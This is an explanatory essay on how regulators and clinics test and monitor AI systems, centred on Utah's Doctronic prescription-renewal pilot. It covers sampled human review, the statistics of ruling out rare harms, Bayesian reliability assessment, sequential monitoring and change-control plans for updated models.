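Doctors working for Doctronic did the first reviews. The agreement refers to the company's "in-house licensed physicians", and Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic* quotes the founders saying much the same. The company's employees therefore grade a test that the company wants to pass. They may still be strict, since they could face complaints over a bad renewal, but outsiders can't tell whether they are.

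The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) wrote to the state that doctors under pressure to work quickly may rubber-stamp the AI's recommendations. Even a modest tendency to do this could change a result. For example, doctors working alone might refuse 3% of renewals but approve a third of those when they can see that the AI recommended them. The observed disagreement rate would then fall from 3% to 2%, and the chance of meeting Legion's 98% mark would rise from 13% to 44%.

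There are two fairly cheap ways to check for this. A doctor could record a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, or the state could slip invented cases with a clear error into the doctors' queue. Airport security tests its screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons into luggage scans. If the doctors caught all of 20 planted errors, the state could conclude, at 95% confidence, that they miss fewer than 14% of errors of that kind.

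The doctors in the five-month data could also miss problems because they judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites medical researchers who found nothing in the public materials to show that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, need regular blood tests. If a patient's last test was abnormal and neither the AI nor the reviewer has the result, both may approve the renewal, and the case would count as an agreement.

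### The licensing board's criterion and the state's

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board wrote to the state asking it to suspend the pilot. They argued that each refill requires a doctor to reassess the patient, adjust doses safely, and look for side effects and new drug interactions (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They also objected that nobody had consulted the board.

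A day after the medical board called for a halt to Utah's AI prescription pilot, the state refused. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician was still approving every renewal. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and invited the board to look at the agreement rates. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the department also said state law did not require it to consult the board. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, describes the pilot's overseers as five AI specialists, none of them doctors.

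The two sides disagree partly about who should have been asked, but they also hold different criteria for a good renewal. The board compares the AI with a doctor who reconsiders the treatment each time. Doctronic observes in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy took up the same comparison in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). When considering whether to require access to a patient's existing medical records, it weighed the advantages of access against the information doctors ordinarily have when they renew.

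The agreement uses both of these criteria, measuring the AI against "established clinical standards" and "physician decision-making patterns". The two conflict if many doctors renew prescriptions without following the guidelines. The 9% of renewals for which doctors wanted more information may be the cases on which the two criteria give different results. A reviewer who asks what a busy clinic would do might accept most of these renewals, and Doctronic could then probably meet Legion's pass mark. The same decisions would almost certainly fail if the reviewer asked what the guidelines require.

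### The pilot after nine months

Doctronic reported 2,317 renewal requests from January to September 2026. The AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to Nonalgorithmic, which draws on data that journalists obtained and KUER published in October. This is hard to reconcile with the five-month data, since 72% of 2,317 would be about 1,670 renewals. The 72% probably covers only cases that reached a decision. If requests drop out earlier because the system can't read a label or the patient gives up, the agreement rate describes only those that remain.

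It is also unclear why doctors were still approving every renewal in July, when the number of requests was far above 250. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, described the same arrangement in October. The company may be counting 250 per drug class after all, and 600 renewals over nine classes would average about 67 each. Or the state may be treating 250 as a minimum and waiting for better evidence. The state's reply to the licensing board made the next phase conditional on consistent safety but gave no number.

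The state has also adjusted what it measures. According to its status page, it agreed with Doctronic that the pilot would focus on core safety measures first and add economic and public health outcomes later, including effects on particular groups of patients. Starting with safety makes sense, and postponing the other outcomes doesn't weaken the safety test as relaxing a failed criterion would. But the early agreement rates provide little evidence of whether the system works equally well for, say, older patients. After the licensing board protested, the state also removed two drugs from the list, so the population of cases changed during the test.

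Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state. Nonalgorithmic reports that in 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI and the case raised a safety concern. If all 13 are among the fewer than 600 renewals that the AI completed, they make up more than 2%, which is above Legion's first limit. That figure would underestimate disagreement, because it leaves out cases in which only one physician objected.

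If the system reaches its final phase, doctors will check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. At fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, that is three to seven cases a month. If doctors would reject 5% of the system's decisions, a sample of seven would contain no disagreements about 70% of the time. Even if doctors found no disagreements in a year of 10% samples at this volume, about 80 cases, that would show only that the disagreement rate was below 3.7%. The samples will grow if the service does, but while it is small, checking a fixed number of cases each month would be safer than checking a percentage.

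The agreement runs for 12 months from signing and allows one extension of up to a year. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as operating in November 2026, so the state has presumably extended the agreement.

### Outside evaluators from October 2026

Earlier in the year, Mello had criticised the Doctronic pilot for having no plan for independent evaluation, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In October, Utah announced a network of outside evaluators along with the Nolla pilot and two other pilots. August AI will renew medicines for chronic conditions, starting with the less risky ones. Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems, and physical therapists will review the plans at first.

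According to FOX 13, the first evaluators include the Coalition for Health AI, a Stanford research centre and the company Vega Health. They will judge whether a product meets the state's standards of evidence, how it might fail, and what evidence could change a decision to accept or reject it. Answering the last question comes close to setting a pass mark in advance. The state still makes the final decision on which companies may take part.

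The licensing board now has a working group that helps review health applications, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. These changes give graders more independence than Doctronic's had at first. Utah still doesn't treat any of these tests as certification. The Western Journal quotes the AI office's warning that taking part does not mean the state has "approved, endorsed, certified, or vouched for the product."

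### Sampled checks of legal services

Regulators of legal services have taken similar steps but published fewer numbers. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small unpaid debts. The system drafts letters and court documents, and the client approves each step. It is not allowed to suggest case law, because language models sometimes invent cases. The founders planned to check every document at first and later only a sample. The regulator authorised another AI-based firm, LawFairy, in 2026.

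The regulator doesn't seem to have published a pass mark for either firm, or said how many documents solicitors must check before they may switch to sampling. It relies mainly on named solicitors who are responsible for each firm's work and can lose the right to practise. Debt recovery suits sampled checks better than most legal advice does, because court rules specify what a claim form must contain and two solicitors will usually agree on whether one is correct.

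A firm that samples according to risk checks difficult documents more often than routine ones. This is a sensible use of a solicitor's time, but the firm then has to weight the results. Suppose it sends 1,000 routine letters and files 100 court documents in a month, and a solicitor checks a random 50 of each. Five of the 100 checked documents fail. If all five are court documents, they represent about ten faulty documents that month, a failure rate of 0.9%. If four are court documents and one is a letter, the letter alone represents about 20 faulty letters, and the rate is 2.5%. Both samples would pass a rule such as "at most 5 failures in 100".

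Utah's Supreme Court has run a separate sandbox for legal services since 2020. It admits firms owned by non-lawyers and providers that are not lawyers, including software. The court's office audits samples of their work and tracks complaints about three kinds of harm: a wrong or inappropriate legal result, a client who loses rights through ignorance or bad advice, and a client who buys a service they didn't need. These are closer to a written criterion than "clinical appropriateness" in Doctronic's agreement, although lawyers could still dispute what counts as an inappropriate result.

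The office doesn't seem to have published a numerical pass mark for its audits, and the complaints can't replace one because a tenant who gets bad advice and loses her home may never learn that better advice existed. If one in 20 badly advised clients complains, a provider that fails 5% of its clients will receive one complaint for every 400 clients.

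## Does a pass hold for rare harms, new users and updated systems?

Even if the experts marked every answer by the same criterion, the clinic's 181-case plan would work as designed only for fairly common failures, for patients like those in the sample, and for the version of the system that the clinic tested. These limits apply to sampling in any field, and disputes about the criteria make each of them worse.

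### Thirty thousand clean answers

To rule out a serious harm that occurs in at least 1 in 10,000 answers, such as recommending a dangerous combination of drugs, the clinic would need 29,956 answers with no such harm. A system that causes the harm in exactly 1 in 10,000 answers would pass that test with probability 0.9999²⁹⁹⁵⁶, just under 0.05. At ten minutes an answer, one doctor would need about 5,000 hours to check them, or nearly three years of full-time work. Even a system ten times safer than the limit has a 26% chance of failing. A plan that allows one harmful answer requires about 47,400 answers.

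Testers need fewer cases if they know where the harm can occur. As Zhao (2026) notes in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, they can test failure-prone cases more often than those cases arise in use and then reweight the results. If dangerous combinations can arise only for patients on blood thinners, who make up 1% of cases, the clinic needs to show only that the system harms fewer than 1 in 100 of them, which takes 299 clean answers. Those answers provide no evidence about the other 99% of patients, so the clinic needs another reason to think they are safe.

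Disagreement matters much more at these rates. If 1 case in 1,000 has no answer that satisfies both of two camps, one camp must reject at least 1 answer in 2,000, which is five times the limit. Grading mistakes matter too, because a grader who wrongly fails 1 sound answer in 1,000 will report about 30 harmful answers in a perfect set of 30,000. The clinic can reduce both problems by defining the harm narrowly, for example as a tenfold overdose, which even doctors who disagree about antibiotics will agree is dangerous.

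### The argument over safety-critical software

Engineers encountered these numbers when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear reactors. Two 1993 papers argued that testing could not show that such software was safe enough.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement of at most one chance in a billion of failure during a ten-hour flight. A program that just met it would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years to appear. Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement didn't make testing practical. In one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

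Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, gave a rule for a tester who begins with no opinion about a program. After any period without a failure, the program has about an even chance of running for another period of the same length without failing. By this rule, a clinic that has just seen 30,000 answers with no harmful ones has about an even chance of seeing at least one in the next 30,000. Littlewood and Strigini thought better statistics could not solve the problem, because there was too little evidence to analyse.

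A limit of 1 in 10,000 is much less strict than the aircraft requirement, and an AI system can produce 30,000 answers quickly. Butler and Finelli accepted that testing could work for programs that receive few inputs and can be run much faster than in normal use, but added that testers must work out whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than running the program. With medical advice, checking the answers is nearly all of the work.

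A vendor might offer a second AI system to check the adviser's answers. If the adviser gives 1 harmful answer in 1,000 and the checker catches nine in ten of these, only 1 in 10,000 should reach a patient. To show at 95% confidence that the checker misses fewer than one in ten, testers would need to see it catch 29 harmful answers without a miss. Experts would have to mark about 29,000 of the adviser's answers to find that many, so the checker saves almost no grading.

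The vendor could measure the checker on other harmful answers instead, and assume it does equally well on the adviser's. Butler and Finelli criticised a similar assumption about aircraft software, that separately written programs fail independently. They cite an experiment in which 27 versions of a program, run on a million inputs, failed together far more often than independence would imply. An adviser and a checker trained on similar text may likewise fail on the same questions.

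Littlewood and Strigini advised designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on extremely reliable software. They cited British nuclear guidelines, under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Other safeguards had to provide any further reliability needed. A clinic could follow this advice by sending every question about chest pain to a nurse.

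### Adding what the assessor already believes

An assessor can use Bayesian inference to combine test results with other evidence, such as how the developer built the system and how earlier versions performed. But the conclusion can depend mostly on what the assessor believed before testing. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, testers who ran a program for 1,000 hours could claim that it would typically run for a million hours before failing only if they had essentially believed this beforehand.

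*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs they can justify. The method then considers every prior opinion consistent with those beliefs and reports the least favourable result.

For example, suppose an assessor is 80% sure that the harm rate is at most 1 in 100,000 and has no other opinion about the rate. In the least favourable case, the 80% probability is all on a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000, and the other 20% is on a rate just above the clinic's limit of 1 in 10,000. Each clean answer then multiplies the odds that the system is within the limit by only 1.00009. The table shows how many clean answers the assessor needs to become 95% sure that the system is within the limit.

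| Prior confidence in a rate of 1 in 100,000 or less | Clean answers needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts out 95% sure that a system meets the requirement needs no testing to reach 95% confidence, so the conclusion depends on whether that prior confidence is justified. A good track record supports only modest confidence. Littlewood and Strigini quote a formula that gives a developer whose first five systems all met the requirement a 6 in 7 chance of meeting it with the sixth. The formula assumes that the sixth system resembles the others, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no good way to measure similarity for software.

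After one harmful answer, the assessor's worst-case confidence in this example drops to zero, and no number of clean answers can restore it. This is because the 80% might have been a belief that the system was perfect, which the harmful answer has disproved. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive a general solution and show that the assessor can avoid this collapse by also stating that the system is probably not perfect.

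Even then, a cautious assessment needs many test cases. In one of their examples, the assessor wants to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 cases without failing. An assessor who begins by treating all failure rates as equally likely needs 4,602 failure-free cases. One who states that opinion only for three broad ranges of failure rate needs 46,861, or 52,320 in total if one case fails. These calculations assume that the cases are independent and equally likely to fail. Salako and Muhammad report that even small correlations between cases can have a significant effect.

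Disputes affect both the prior and the results. A doctor who distrusts AI advice may start with a 20% probability that the claim is true and a colleague with 90%, each with reasons. If they then disagree about whether a single answer was harmful, the one who counts it as harmful may have to give up the claim, while the other needs only a few thousand more harmless answers to support it.

### What monthly reviews can catch

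Many clinics will accept a system on weaker evidence and keep checking it. Utah plans monthly sampled reviews for its prescription pilots. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases a month, 1 in 1,000 of its answers is harmful, and doctors review a random 5%. Each month, the 50 reviewed cases would have a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) of including a harmful one. The doctors would find the first one after about 20 months on average, and by then about 20 patients would have received harmful advice. At 50 cases a month, collecting 29,956 clean answers would take about 50 years.

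Targeted reviews find more harmful answers than random ones. If an AI grader picks out the 50 most suspicious answers each month, and these include half of the harmful ones, the doctors will see at least one harmful answer in 39% of months. But they can't use these answers to estimate the overall failure rate, because the sample isn't random. A clinic that wants both the estimate and the early warning needs some random reviews and some targeted ones.

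Reviews can also show that a system has become worse. The standard method, which Shiryaev and Roberts developed in the 1960s, resembles the gambler's bets in sequential testing. Because the change could come at any time, a new gambler joins with one dollar before every reviewed answer and bets that the failure rate has just risen from 1% to 5%. A failure multiplies each gambler's money by 5, and a clean answer multiplies it by 0.96. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and the gamblers' total grows by an average of one dollar per answer. If the alarm goes off when the total reaches $1,000, the average time to a false alarm is therefore at least 1,000 answers, or 20 months at 50 reviews a month.

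If every twentieth answer starts to fail after a long clean run, the gamblers' total passes $1,000 at the fourth failure, after 80 reviews. In that time the system handles 1,600 cases and gives about 80 patients bad advice. Zhou and colleagues use a version in which all the gamblers share a single starting dollar. With the alarm set at $20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. But gamblers who join late have very little to bet with, so this version is slow to detect late changes.

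A change in either the system or the graders can set off the alarm. If a doctor from a stricter camp joins the reviews, the failure rate may jump from 1% to 5%. To find out which has changed, the clinic can mix some previously graded answers into each month's reviews. If the new doctor also fails more of these than earlier reviewers did, the system has probably not changed.

### Patients the clinic never sampled

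As the two clinics with different shares of children showed, a pass applies only to the population that the testers sampled. Zhao adds that users may have different requirements, and that rewording a question can change a language model's behaviour even when the task stays the same.

A test at one clinic sometimes gives an upper limit on the failure rate at another. Suppose a test has shown that the system's failure rate at the first clinic is below 5%, and no kind of question is more than three times as common at the second. If the system answers each kind equally well in both places, its failure rate at the second clinic is below 15%. The test gives no such limit for kinds of question that never arose at the first clinic. If a tenth of the second clinic's patients write in a language that nobody used in the test, the system might fail all of them.

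If the first clinic kept its marks and recorded the type of each question, the second could reweight the marks to match the mix of questions its own patients ask. The estimate would be rough, because the sample contains at most four failures. Reweighting can't account for a different criterion, so if the second clinic's doctors disagree with the first's about what makes a good answer, they would have to mark the answers again.

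### Searching for a group that the system fails

Zhou and colleagues' adaptive audit addresses part of this problem by searching for groups in which a system does badly, without requiring the groups to be specified beforehand. It trains small neural networks on the results so far to predict which questions the system will get wrong, then draws the next question from the 5% with the worst predicted performance. If no group appears to fall below the standard, it tries questions for which its predictions are less certain.

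One gambler bets that the system performs below the standard on each group the auditor picks. As with the clinic's changing rubrics, the auditor makes each choice before seeing the result, so this gambler has at most a 5% chance of reaching $20 if no group falls below the standard. After a set number of cases, 40 in the main simulations, a second gambler starts betting that the groups are good enough. The system fails the audit if the first gambler reaches $20 first, and passes if the second does. The two claims under test can't both be true, so each gambler can use the full 5% error allowance.

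Zhou and colleagues first tried this on 448 graduate-level science questions, with simulated right and wrong answers. They required 85% accuracy and made the simulated system worse at chemistry, where its accuracy was between 25% and 40% in the most extreme version. Adaptive searches found the weakness much more often than sampling plans fixed in advance. An auditor that knew the weak group from the start could finish in 15 to 25 questions.

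They then audited a real program that reads clinical notes and extracts social information, such as whether a patient has stable housing. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The required level was 83%, so the program passed overall but failed in some categories. The auditor concentrated on the weak categories without being told what the categories were.

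Such an audit would complement the clinic's random sample, which estimates how often ordinary patients get a bad answer. The audit looks only for groups that make up at least 5% of cases, so it could easily miss a fault that affects 1 patient in 1,000. If the auditor has to write its own questions, a group it finds may be much rarer among real patients than in those questions.

When the criteria are disputed, an auditor looking for failures will also pick out questions on which experts disagree. If the program agrees with human annotators 58% of the time, it may be reading those notes badly, or the annotators may also disagree with each other about them. The clinic can check by having a second expert mark the same answers.

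### Testing an updated system

The system usually changes before a clinic can collect enough evidence about rare harms. A clinic with 1,000 cases a month would need two and a half years to grade 30,000, even if it graded every answer. By then the vendor would probably have replaced the model, and the clinic should treat the new model as a new product until evidence shows otherwise.

Even a small repair can make software worse. Littlewood and Strigini report that some large systems eventually reach a point where the next fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Salako and Muhammad describe a rule from earlier work that is stricter than discarding the old results after a fix and testing again from the beginning. It still counts the failure and assumes that the fix changed nothing. In their example, which treats all failure rates as equally likely before testing, a program that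 fails once needs 9,229 cases in total. Starting again would take at most 9,204, even if the failure came on the last case of the first test.

A model's past record may overstate its reliability after retraining. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) warns that data from an old system often describe its successor poorly, and recommends asking experts how much they expect reliability to change. Murphy et al. (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, propose checking after each change which parts of the evidence for a product still hold. Testers can often reuse the test questions and rubric for a retrained AI adviser, but they can't assume its failure rate is unchanged.

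When a system makes simple decisions, such as whether to renew a prescription, the clinic can also compare the old and new versions without doctors, by running both on 5,000 past requests and counting how often they differ. If they differ on 1% of requests, the new version's failure rate is at most about one percentage point higher than the old one's, and doctors need to review only the 50 cases where they differ. Written advice is harder to compare. One doctor may think that "come back if you're worried" and "come back in two days" are the same advice, while another may think that only the second is safe.

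### Changes approved in advance

Manufacturers of medical devices that use AI can include a predetermined change control plan in their first application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024). If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, explains that the plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their effects.

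The FDA first published this guidance in final form in December 2024. The current version on its website, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the guidance covers all three main routes to the US market and explains when a change still requires a new application.

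For the clinic's system, a plan might let the vendor retrain the model on new drug guidelines, as long as the retrained model passes a fresh 181-case test with at most 4 failures. Like a list of rubrics drawn up before a test, the plan prevents the vendor from choosing the standard after seeing the results. It should also limit the chance of error over the whole series of updates, as with repeated revisions of a rubric.

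The plan must also specify a criterion for good performance, and medical opinion may change before the next update. If the plan requires immediate antibiotics for ear infections and doctors later favour waiting, the vendor can keep passing the agreed test with advice that most doctors would reject.
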